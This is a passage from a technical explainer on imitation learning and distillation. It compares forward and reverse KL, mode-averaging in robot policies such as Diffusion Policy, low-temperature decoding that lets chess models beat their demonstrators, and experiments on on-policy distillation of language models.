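| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 49.3 | 42.7 | Almost always |
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.6 | 18.2 | 38% |
| Gaussian, mean +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.69 | 3 in ten million |
| Two Gaussians, at −1 and +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 in ten million |

Among single Gaussians, the policy that passes safely on the right scores worst under forward KL, because it gives almost no probability to what half the demonstrators did. Even a policy that nearly always crashes scores better. Under reverse KL, the safe policy scores best by a wide margin. Its divergence of 0.69 is −log ½, the penalty for ignoring the drivers who went left. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that averaging over modes can be dangerous, and that researchers often recommend reverse KL for this reason.

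The policy in the last row of the table, a mixture of two Gaussians, can copy the demonstrators exactly, so it is the best policy under both divergences. The direction of the KL matters only because a single Gaussian cannot represent two routes.

### Four effects with different remedies

Discussions of mode-covering often confuse four effects. One is averaging, in which the regression policy outputs a compromise that no demonstrator chose. It occurs when the policy family is too simple, and using a family that can represent several modes removes it. Averaging does no harm if the compromise is a good action. For example, if all the drivers aimed for +1 with unsteady hands, their mean would be a steadier version of what they did.

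A single, consistent driver can also cause averaging. Suppose the driver always passes on the side the car is already on. The correct action jumps from −1 to +1 as the car's starting position crosses the centre line, but a network that computes a continuous function has to pass through every value in between. For some starting positions near the line, it steers into the obstacle. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this behaviour on simple functions with a sudden jump.

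Leakage is the probability a learner gives to actions that no demonstrator took. The wide Gaussian leaks because of its shape, but a flexible policy can leak too. Suppose a learner copies both routes correctly 99% of the time and otherwise picks a position uniformly between −2 and 2. A quarter of those positions hit the obstacle, so the learner crashes at 0.25% of obstacles. On a road with 100 obstacles, it has a 22% chance of crashing at least once. Yet the leak adds only 0.01 per obstacle to the log loss. More data and a more expressive model reduce leakage, but it disappears only if the model can give those actions a probability of zero.

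Pooling occurs when a learner faithfully copies demonstrators who differ in skill. If one of the ten drivers in the earlier example is a novice who steers straight at the obstacle, a perfect copy of the group crashes 10% of the time. A more expressive model cannot help, because it copies the novice more exactly. Better data can help, and so can taking only the most probable actions, which a later section covers.

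Plan-switching occurs when a learner's input doesn't include its earlier choices. Suppose each driver picks a side and takes ten steps of 0.1 in that direction. The learner's input includes neither its sideways position nor its earlier steering, so at every step its best prediction is left or right with equal probability. It gives both options the correct probability, but it chooses between them ten times instead of once. The steps mostly cancel, and it ends up in front of the obstacle 89% of the time. It crashes half the time if it chooses five steps at a time, and never if it chooses all ten together.

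| Effect | Crash rate in the example | Can it put the learner below the average demonstrator? | Does a more expressive action distribution remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 100% | Yes, if the compromise is a bad action | Yes |
| Leakage | 38% for the wide Gaussian | Yes | It reduces it |
| Pooling | 10% | No, only below the better ones | No |
| Plan-switching | 89% | Yes | Only if it covers whole sequences of actions |

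Giving the learner a memory or a view of its position also prevents plan-switching.

### Implicit behaviour cloning and Diffusion Policy

Implicit behaviour cloning is one of several ways robotics researchers have tried to represent more than one good action. The network receives an observation and a candidate action, and outputs a number called the energy. Training lowers the energy of demonstrated actions and raises it for random alternatives. The robot then searches for the action with the lowest energy. Two separate actions can both have low energy while all the actions between them have high energy, and the best action can change abruptly as the observation changes.

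Florence and colleagues compared this method with squared-error regression on a robot arm that pushes blocks, with 60 trials per method and task.

| Task | Implicit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Push the red block to its target, then the green one | 85.0% | 35.0% |
| Push both blocks, in either order, to either target | 88.3% | 55.0% |
| Insert a block into a slot with 1 mm of tolerance | 83.3% | 6.7% |
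| Sort eight blocks by colour | 48.3% | 19.6% |

The gap between regression and the implicit policy was largest for the insertion, at 77 percentage points. It was 50 points when the order was fixed and 33 when the order was free. This suggests that averaging between modes isn't the main problem for regression, since the free-order task should then have shown the largest gap. However, the gaps aren't strictly comparable, partly because the free-order task had 410 demonstrations and the fixed-order one had 95. Florence and colleagues explain the insertion result by discontinuity, since the robot has to nudge the block just far enough and then change its movement abruptly. In a simulated task with a sudden switch between goals and only one correct action at any moment, the implicit policy succeeded 95% of the time with up to 16 dimensions, while regression managed this only with up to eight.

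*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the method behind many image generators to robot actions. Training adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy sequence and the robot's observation. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a sequence of actions remains. Different starting noise can lead to different modes. Training still lowers a bound on the forward KL, so the method avoids averaging by using a more expressive family of policies instead of a different divergence.

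Diffusion Policy also addresses plan-switching, because it samples a whole sequence of actions at once. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go round the block on either side. Chi and colleagues show their policy using both sides across attempts but keeping to one side within each attempt. Another method, BET, could represent both sides at each step but kept alternating between them. Executing eight actions before replanning worked best on most tasks, since longer sequences made the robot slow to react.

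Across 15 tasks, the method improved success by an average of 46.9% over the best earlier results. One test used a simulated kitchen with seven objects, where each demonstrator completed four tasks in an order of their choice. The method completed at least four tasks in 96% to 99% of attempts, compared with 44% for BET. On a real robot, it succeeded at Push-T in 95% of trials, compared with 20% for a recurrent network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians and 0% for implicit behaviour cloning. The overlap between the block and the target was 0.80, slightly below the 0.84 in the human demonstrations.

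These comparisons don't isolate the effect of averaging, because all the rival methods could already represent several modes. Chi and colleagues attribute the failures of implicit behaviour cloning largely to unstable training, which depends on the random alternative actions the method uses to estimate probabilities. The choice of network also mattered. When a robot had to push two blocks into two squares in any order, Diffusion Policy placed both in 94% of attempts with a transformer but in only 11% with a convolutional network.

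### Do the demonstrations have several modes?

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) presents strong evidence against the usual explanation of these results, which is that ordinary behaviour cloning averages between modes and Diffusion Policy does not. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) still describes Diffusion Policy's success this way.

Pan and colleagues used the same networks to compare regression with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns to move random noise towards a demonstrated action. Earlier studies had usually given the newer methods larger and better networks than regression. With the same networks, regression did about as well as flow matching on most of 28 benchmarks. It fell behind by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mainly those needing high precision.

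They then tested whether the flow policies had learned several modes by averaging 64 of a policy's sampled actions, which should sharply reduce success if those actions belong to different routes. Success fell only from 97% to 95% in Push-T, from 99% to 97% in the kitchen task and from 80% to 76% in Tool-Hang, where the robot hangs up a tool. Even when the robot stood exactly on the T's axis of symmetry, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. This conflicts with the two-sided behaviour that Chi and colleagues showed, although they studied diffusion policies rather than flow policies.

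Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to the number of dimensions in an observation. With a few hundred demonstrations and many dimensions, the data seldom contain two different actions for nearly the same observation, so a regression network can learn different actions for slightly different observations. In the kitchen tasks, small differences in the starting position led the regression network to different choices, and it completed the tasks in about as many different orders as the flow policy did. When Pan and colleagues trained a regression network on data with two different actions for the same state, it did output an action between the two.

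*MARS Policy* (2026) reports that flow matching learns several valid paths in a two-dimensional navigation task. The result fits this explanation, since paths in two dimensions often pass through nearly the same point.

Another of their tests is more consistent with the older view. They collected new demonstrations from a trained flow policy with its randomness switched off, so that it always took the same action for the same observation. Flow succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58% when trained on the original human data, compared with 72% and 64% on the new data. Disagreement between demonstrators cannot explain the remaining eight-point gap, but more than half of the original gap disappeared. Human inconsistency may therefore have caused some of that difference, or a network's actions may be easier for another network to fit.

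To find what else helps, Pan and colleagues built a policy that makes a first guess at the action and then refines it once. During training, the refinement step receives a slightly noisy version of the correct action. The policy is deterministic when used and does not try to represent a distribution, but it performed as well as flow matching. On ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, it reached 82.2%, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for squared-error regression. They suggest that such refinement keeps actions plausible in unfamiliar states, which would make it a partial remedy for compounding errors.

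*Physical AI* reports similar success rates on LIBERO for a diffusion policy and for regression on the absolute error |a − c|. Absolute error is lowest at the median, while squared error is lowest at the mean, and this difference matters when there are two modes. If 51% of the drivers in the obstacle example go right, the mean is 0.02, but the median is 0.79, well clear of the obstacle. Regression on absolute error therefore tends to follow the larger group. If exactly half go each way, nearly every position between the two groups has the same loss, so nothing steers the learner away from the middle.

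So averaging does happen, but it explains less of the difference between robot policies than researchers long assumed. It should matter more where many demonstrators pass through the same states. Pan and colleagues leave open how much it matters for robots trained on many tasks at once.

### Noisy and unskilled demonstrators

Expressive policies help much less with poor demonstrations. Chi and colleagues trained policies on either 200 demonstrations from proficient operators or 300 from operators of mixed skill. In a two-armed transport task, Diffusion Policy with a transformer succeeded 84% of the time when trained on the proficient demonstrations and 35% when trained on the mixed ones. The recurrent network with a mixture of Gaussians fell from 47% to 20%. Both success rates fell by more than half, even though the mixed set was larger. Pooling operators of different skill probably explains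 only part of the drop, because varied demonstrations are also harder to fit.

If someone has recorded how well each demonstration went, an engineer can discard the worst. When Florence and colleagues kept only the better half of several sets of human demonstrations, the score of implicit behaviour cloning rose from 1.45 to 2.18 and from 1.51 to 2.25 on two kitchen datasets, but fell slightly on a task with a pen. Squared-error regression gained less from the filtering, and its score fell on one of the two kitchen datasets.

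In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey try to correct demonstrations without knowing their quality. They treat each recorded action as the action the person intended plus an error. Their loss allows any action within a chosen distance of the recorded one and rewards the policy for being confident. A network tends to give similar outputs in similar states, so the policy learns a simple pattern that stays close to most of the data.

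Twenty people used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey, and sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, policies trained with the new loss hit the puck significantly more often than those trained with ordinary behaviour cloning. If the chosen distance is much larger than the demonstrators' errors, the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than ordinary cloning. Every policy in the comparison was a single Gaussian, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more expressive policy would have improved as much.

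Another method in the comparison shifts the policy towards the most common action in each state. It sometimes did best when simulated demonstrators usually acted perfectly and otherwise made random errors, because the most common action was then the right one. It fails when most of the demonstrations are poor.

### Are language models expressive enough?

A language model gives each possible next token its own probability, so it doesn't have to average the choices of different writers. If half the writers in its data say "left" and half say "right", it can give each word 50%, and there is no token halfway between them. It also conditions each prediction on the text it has already written, which lets it keep to one plan. The objection that large language models don't average is therefore correct about single tokens, and switching between plans should be less of a problem for them than for a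 robot without memory.

Leakage and pooling remain. The earlier example of English and French documents was a case of leakage. The model that made typing errors in English had the lower log loss, because giving the rare French documents too little probability raised the loss more than the typing errors did. Larger models should have to make fewer such compromises.

Small models trained to copy larger ones have to compromise more. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, point out that forward KL only pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, so a less expressive student may settle on a compromise between the teacher's options. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, argue that matching the teacher's whole distribution can overwhelm a small student. In part of their method, the teacher only ranks tokens that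 the student has proposed.

Pooling affects a large model as much as a small one. If a tenth of the answers in the training data are wrong, and nothing in the question or the style reveals which ones, a model that imitates the data perfectly gives wrong answers a tenth of the time.

### What reverse KL gives up

The single Gaussian that minimises reverse KL in the obstacle example never goes left, so it has no other route if roadworks close the right-hand side. Similarly, a language model can lose all but one way of opening a story or approaching a problem. Its repeated attempts at the same question then tend to fail together, so taking the most common answer helps less.

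Reverse KL does not always lose diversity. If the family contains the demonstrator's policy, both divergences are zero only for an exact copy. Li and colleagues show this by splitting the reverse KL between a student q and its teacher p into two sums over the tokens v in the vocabulary:

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)\;+\;\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$$

The first sum rewards the student for writing what the teacher considers probable, and the second rewards it for spreading its probability. If training gives them weights w and 1 − w, the best student is

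$$q(v)\propto p(v)^{\,w/(1-w)}$$

With equal weights the exponent is 1, so the student copies the teacher exactly. With w = 0.75 the exponent is 3, and the student turns a teacher's 70–30 choice between two words into 93–7.

Li and colleagues vary w from token to token, giving more weight to the first sum where the teacher is more certain. They set w = 1 − H/log |V|, where H is the entropy of the teacher's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The best student under this formula still loses much of the teacher's variety. With 50,000 tokens and a teacher that splits its probability 60–40 between two of them, the exponent is about 15, and the best student picks the likelier token 99.8% of the time. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that their students generally match the teacher's entropy more closely, so training probably stops well short of this optimum.

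Reverse KL doesn't necessarily select the best behaviour either. A narrow policy that copies one group of demonstrators has a reverse KL of −log k, where k is that group's share. If 60% of the drivers are novices who steer into the obstacle and the rest split equally between the two safe sides, copying the novices gives a lower reverse KL (0.51) than copying either safe group (1.61). Training can also settle on a smaller group, depending on where it starts.

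Reverse KL is also harder to use in practice. Forward KL averages over the demonstrators' actions, so recordings are enough to estimate it. Reverse KL requires knowing how probable the learner's actions would have been for the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* estimates this by training a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, or by asking the demonstrator about states the learner reaches. In its experiments, the reverse-KL policies settled on one mode, while the forward-KL policies steered between modes. The method with a second network can be slow to converge. If the demonstrator is a teacher model, no such estimate is needed, because the teacher can compute the probability of anything the student writes.

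## When an imitator does better than its demonstrators

A faithful copy performs exactly as well as its demonstrator, so an imitator that does better must differ from the demonstrator in some useful way. The best-studied way to create such a difference is to change how the trained policy picks actions, without retraining it. Chess models that learned only from weak players have outplayed all of them this way.

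### Sampling temperature

The sampling temperature, τ, controls how strongly a policy favours its most probable actions. It raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature τ = 1, the policy samples actions with the probabilities it learned in training. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely actions, and as τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely action.

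Suppose that in some chess position every demonstrator picks the best move 60% of the time and each of four bad moves 10% of the time. In a second position, they find the best move 40% of the time and all make the same mistake the other 60%. An imitator that has learned these frequencies perfectly then picks the best move this often:

| Temperature | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
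| 2 | 38% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the imitator is as good as its demonstrators in both positions. Greedy decoding makes it always right in the first and always wrong in the second. The recordings don't distinguish the two kinds of position, because one move has a frequency of 60% in both.

Whether a low temperature helps depends on how common each kind of position is. If the demonstrators' errors are scattered in a share s of positions and shared in the rest, greedy decoding is right in s of all positions, and a faithful copy is right in 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s). In this example, greedy decoding does better only if s is above one half.

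### What the theorem says

The researchers behind *Transcendence* define the effect in their title as scoring higher than the best of the demonstrators. They assume that k demonstrators all face the same inputs, each supplying an equal share of the data, and that the learner has unlimited data and copies the mixture exactly. Write R(π) for the average reward of policy π. Like the copy of the ten drivers in the earlier example, this one only matches the group's average:

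$$R(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\pi_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(\pi_i)$$

So under these assumptions, an imitator must depart from faithful imitation to beat the best demonstrator. Their second result is that sampling at any sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if greedy decoding does. The problem is then whether the most common output is a good one, which depends on the demonstrators.

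Greedy decoding works like a vote among the demonstrators, but it can also improve on a single player who knows the best move and sometimes picks at random, because each random move is rare. It can work even when most demonstrators don't know the best move. Suppose ten demonstrators each play perfectly in a different tenth of positions and otherwise choose at random among five moves. Each plays the best move 28% of the time. In any position, the mixture gives the best move a probability of 28% and each of the other four 18%, so greedy decoding always finds the best move, although nine of the ten demonstrators are guessing.

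### The chess models

To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site with about a billion games from the first ten months of 2023. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The first trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models received no board positions, player ratings or rules.

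Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three difficulty levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They outperformed the players in their data only at low temperatures. The 1000 model's gain of around 500 points is large, since a player with that advantage can expect about 95% of the points under the usual rating formula.

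The researchers also used Stockfish to judge the first model's choices at different temperatures, in positions from 100 of its games.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's top move | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain in winning chances is only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions it is more than five. One would expect this if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose games through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

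The third model did not get past 1500, the highest rating in its data. The researchers hypothesize that the players in that data were too alike. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. As evidence, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found less variety in the data with the higher rating ceiling. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measurement leaves out much of the middle of the game. Low variety is also ambiguous, since players may agree on a mistake or on the right move.

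The results also allow a simpler explanation, which is that 1500 may be roughly the limit for a small network that isn't given the board position, whatever games it is trained on. All three models were networks of this kind, and none got far beyond 1500. Training a larger model on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports a related pattern in Maia, a set of networks that each learned to predict the moves of chess players in one rating band. Each network was usually most accurate at predicting players one band above those it learned from. This fits the idea that the move a model rates most likely is more consistent than the play of the people it learned from, although the result concerns prediction, not playing strength.

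### How independent are real errors?

Demonstrators often share errors. People repeat the same popular misconceptions, and when the demonstrators are language models, the overlap can be very large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many models on standard tests and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

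*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak voters, as well as shared errors, probably account for some of the shortfall. If a new model were trained on equal numbers of answers from all 15 and copied them perfectly, greedy decoding would make it give the most common answer to each question, so it would do worse than its best demonstrator.

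### Combining specialists

People also differ in what they choose to write about, but the theorem assumes that they all share the same inputs. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes cancelling errors ("skill denoising") from two ways of combining specialists.

They tested all three with simulated demonstrators who wrote about a network of facts with invented names, so that a model could not know the facts from pretraining. For denoising, each demonstrator believed the true version of a fact with a fixed probability and otherwise believed a random false one. With 100 demonstrators who each had 20% of the facts right, a fine-tuned GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators'. For each fact, about 20 demonstrators give the true answer and the other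 80 are spread over many false ones, so the true answer is usually the most common.

Skill selection helps the model because people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal answers in the training data and the doctor wrote 90% of the medical ones, a model that faithfully imitates this data scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%.

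This copy beats both people when sampled at temperature 1. But it does no better than the policy that produced the data, which is also right 84% of the time because the person better suited to a question usually answers it. The gain over each individual comes from this division of labour, so comparing the copy with either one makes imitation look like the source of the improvement.

For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that selection can beat both only if

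$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where r_x(a) is a's average reward on input x and g(a | x) is the probability that a wrote the training example for x. In words, whoever is better at a topic should tend to write more of the data about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and wrote most of the answers, it would hold, but the copy would still do worse than the lawyer alone.

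In the paper's experiments, a model trained on enough demonstrators could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each demonstrator knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the demonstrators kept more strictly to their own subjects. The plots use greedy decoding unless a temperature is stated, so some of this accuracy may come from denoising.

Their third category, skill generalization, covers questions that no demonstrator could answer. One demonstrator might know who directed a film and another where that director was born, but no demonstrator knows both facts, so none can say where the film's director was born. A one-billion-parameter model learned the single facts and 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to the same demonstrator. It correctly answered 34% of questions that needed facts from different demonstrators, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule.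 When it wrote down the intermediate step, such as the director's name, its accuracy rose above 60%.

This is the strongest case against the view that an imitator is limited to what its demonstrators knew. Even so, both facts were in the training data, and the model only had to join them. Lowering the temperature does less, because it only chooses among answers the policy already gives. If every demonstrator guesses evenly among five answers, greedy decoding is right 20% of the time, just as they are. *Transcendence* likewise presents its chess results as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

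### Tokens, moves and whole answers

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most common answer overall. The chess models wrote one character at a time, so this could happen within a single move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move, a pawn move written "e5", while 30% play the knight move "Nd5" and 30% play "Nb5". The most common move is e5, but 60% of the moves begin with "N", so greedy decoding writes "N" and ends up with a bad knight move.

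Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature at each token generally differs from sharpening the distribution of whole answers. In the chess example, cubing the probabilities of complete moves raises the chance of e5 from 40% to 54%. Cubing the probabilities at each character instead, which is a temperature of 1/3, lowers the chance from 40% to 23%.

Their algorithm approximates the first kind of sharpening. It drafts part of an answer, picks a random position, rewrites the text from there and decides whether to keep the new version, based mainly on how probable each complete version is. This needs more computation when the model answers, but no further training. On mathematics problems it nearly matched a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, and it did better on programming problems. These comparisons show that the sampling method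 matters, but not that the imitator beat its demonstrators, because they don't include the people whose text the models learned from.

### News summaries and repetition

The T5 model that outscored the CNN and Daily Mail reference summaries, 5.92 to 5.54, also used a decoding rule that favours probable text. Stiennon and colleagues describe the rule as low-temperature sampling in one place and beam search in another. Length cannot explain the result, since the model's summaries averaged 316 characters and the references 314.

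Copying may explain more of the imitator's advantage. About 69% of the word pairs in T5's summaries matched the article in order, compared with 37% in the references. Labellers liked copied text, giving the first three sentences of the article an average score of 6.23. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that this score would still be 5.68 if those sentences were as short as the references. An imitator could therefore beat these references without summarising especially well.

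Nobody rated summaries sampled from T5 at temperature 1, so the effect of the decoding rule is unknown. OpenAI's supervised model used greedy decoding and copied almost as much as T5, but still scored slightly below the references. Greedy decoding was therefore not enough to beat the references, and it was not enough for the supervised models trained on Reddit summaries either.

Stiennon and colleagues warn that methods such as beam search can cause repetition and other unwanted artefacts. Repetition has reappeared in models that write long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. On problems from a school mathematics contest, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, while the larger model whose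 reasoning it had learned to imitate looped in only 4%.

Greedy decoding can fail even when the demonstrator's most common action is right. For example, a demonstrator might take the correct next step in a proof 70% of the time and restate a known fact the other 30%. If the imitator cannot distinguish the correct step from four other possible steps, log loss leads it to split the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable action, so the imitator restates the fact repeatedly and makes no progress. Small transformers that Pipis and colleagues trained on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions got stuck this way at low temperatures.

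Raising the temperature mostly stopped the reasoning models from looping, but the smaller model still wrote much longer answers than the model it had copied. More randomness lets it escape loops, but it is still less likely than its demonstrator to choose the step that makes progress.

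## Distillation on the student's own outputs

Lowering the temperature changes how an imitator picks among actions it has already learned. When the demonstrator is another model, engineers can also change how the imitator is trained, because the demonstrator can respond to any text, including text that contains the imitator's mistakes.

In ordinary distillation, the teacher model answers prompts and the student trains on those answers. The student can minimise log loss on the teacher's tokens or match the teacher's full next-token distribution at each position. The two objectives agree on average, because the tokens are samples from that distribution. Both minimise forward KL on text the teacher wrote, so the student gets no training in continuing from its own errors.

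### The student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation has the student write the training text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a simple version:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to the same token after the same text.
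3. Each token gets a score, log π_T − log π_S, where π_T is the teacher's probability for it and π_S the student's.
4. An update borrowed from reinforcement learning makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student answers the next batch.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.06, the score is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.4, the score is +0.69. The average score over the tokens the student might write at that position equals minus the reverse KL, so raising the average lowers the reverse KL.

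Distillation on the student's own outputs scores every token, while reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers gives one score for the whole answer. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but a student with four billion parameters treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized most heavily the tokens that began the phrases leading to this mistake. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the working before it. The scores therefore measure how far each token departs from what the teacher would write next, rather than whether the answer is correct.

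The procedure resembles DAgger with a model as the demonstrator. The teacher's probabilities depend on the student's own prefix, so the procedure avoids the flaw that Huszár found in scheduled sampling, where the target stayed the same whatever the student had written.

Gu and colleagues used reverse KL on student-written text in MiniLLM (2023). Agarwal and colleagues presented generalised knowledge distillation in 2024, which mixes student-written text with a fixed dataset and allows a choice of divergences. The Qwen team at Alibaba reported in 2025 that on-policy distillation raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours.

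Thinking Machines tried to replicate that result. They first fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters on 400,000 prompts answered by a larger model, after which it scored 60% on the same contest. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier progress, they estimate that ordinary distillation would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute as on-policy distillation. The higher figure includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

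The second stage used text from the student instead of a teacher, reverse KL instead of forward KL, and a different teacher. Because these changed together, the comparison shows that the recipe works but not which of the changes made it work.

### Two choices and four combinations

One choice in distillation is whose text supplies the prefixes. The other is which direction of KL compares the two models after each prefix. Researchers usually change both together, partly because of how the KL divergence between whole answers breaks down into tokens:

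$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)&=\mathbb{E}_{P_T}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]\\ \mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_T)&=\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

Here P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's distributions over whole answers. Forward KL between these distributions uses prefixes sampled from the teacher, and reverse KL uses prefixes sampled from the student. This pairing is also convenient when only one token is sampled at each position, because forward KL can be estimated from a teacher token and reverse KL from a student token. But a program with access to both models' full next-token distributions can compute either divergence after any prefix.

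| Text used in training | KL direction | Addresses compounding errors? | Addresses mode-covering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Forward | No | No |
| Student's | Forward | Yes | No |
| Teacher's | Reverse | No | Yes |
| Student's | Reverse | Yes | Yes |

The student's own outputs contain its mistakes, so training on them lets the teacher show how to continue from those mistakes, whichever divergence the student minimises. Separately, minimising reverse KL lets a student that cannot learn all the teacher's methods settle on one, whoever wrote the text it is continuing.

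If the student can copy the teacher exactly, the exact copy minimises all four objectives. The choice of objective matters when the student is too small to do so, or when training stops early.

### Varying the two choices separately

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested all four combinations. Their main students were Llama models with one billion parameters, and the teachers were Llama models with eight billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They first trained a separate teacher on each task so that it had something to teach. Each student then trained for 150 steps at one of two learning rates, which set the size of each update. They did every run with three random seeds.

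Averaged over the three tasks, the best combination with student-written text reached 72% and the best with teacher-written text reached 73%. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% whatever the text and learning rate. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The medical task shows how strongly the two choices can interact:

| KL direction | Learning rate | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
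| Forward | Lower | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Forward | Higher | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Reverse | Lower | 5.7% | 69.3% |
| Reverse | Higher | 46.0% | 59.3% |

The 5.7% figure varied a good deal between seeds, and it rose to 27.0% when the researchers sampled the teacher's text at a higher temperature. Still, reverse KL did much worse on the teacher's text than on the student's, while forward KL did slightly better.

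Piskorz and colleagues explain this with the gradients. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token v and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivatives of the two divergences with respect to the student's logit are

$$\text{forward:}\quad \pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)\right]$$

If the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives the second only 0.001, the derivative of forward KL for the second token is −0.499, which strongly pushes its probability up. The derivative of reverse KL is −0.007, about 70 times weaker. The teacher's text often contains good tokens that the student would rarely produce, and reverse KL does little to help the student learn them.

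Reverse KL can also give too strong a signal. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the derivative of reverse KL is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the teacher's probability shrinks. The derivative of forward KL never exceeds 1. This helps explain why results with reverse KL got much worse when the researchers stopped capping the size of the updates.

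They also varied the source of the text gradually, sampling each token from a blend of the two models:

$$\pi_m(v)\;\propto\;\pi_S(v)^{(1+m)/2}\,\pi_T(v)^{(1-m)/2}$$

The text comes from the teacher when m = −1 and from the student when m = 1. Values below −1 or above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two models. On Countdown, accuracy with forward KL stayed above 80% across the whole range of m. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL did well on text that favoured the student but did worse on text that favoured the teacher.

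Student-written text had a clear advantage on harder problems. When models trained on puzzles with three numbers were tested on puzzles with four, those trained on more student-like text scored 10% to 15% higher under both divergences. This advantage did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning, after which the best results came from models trained on the teacher's text.

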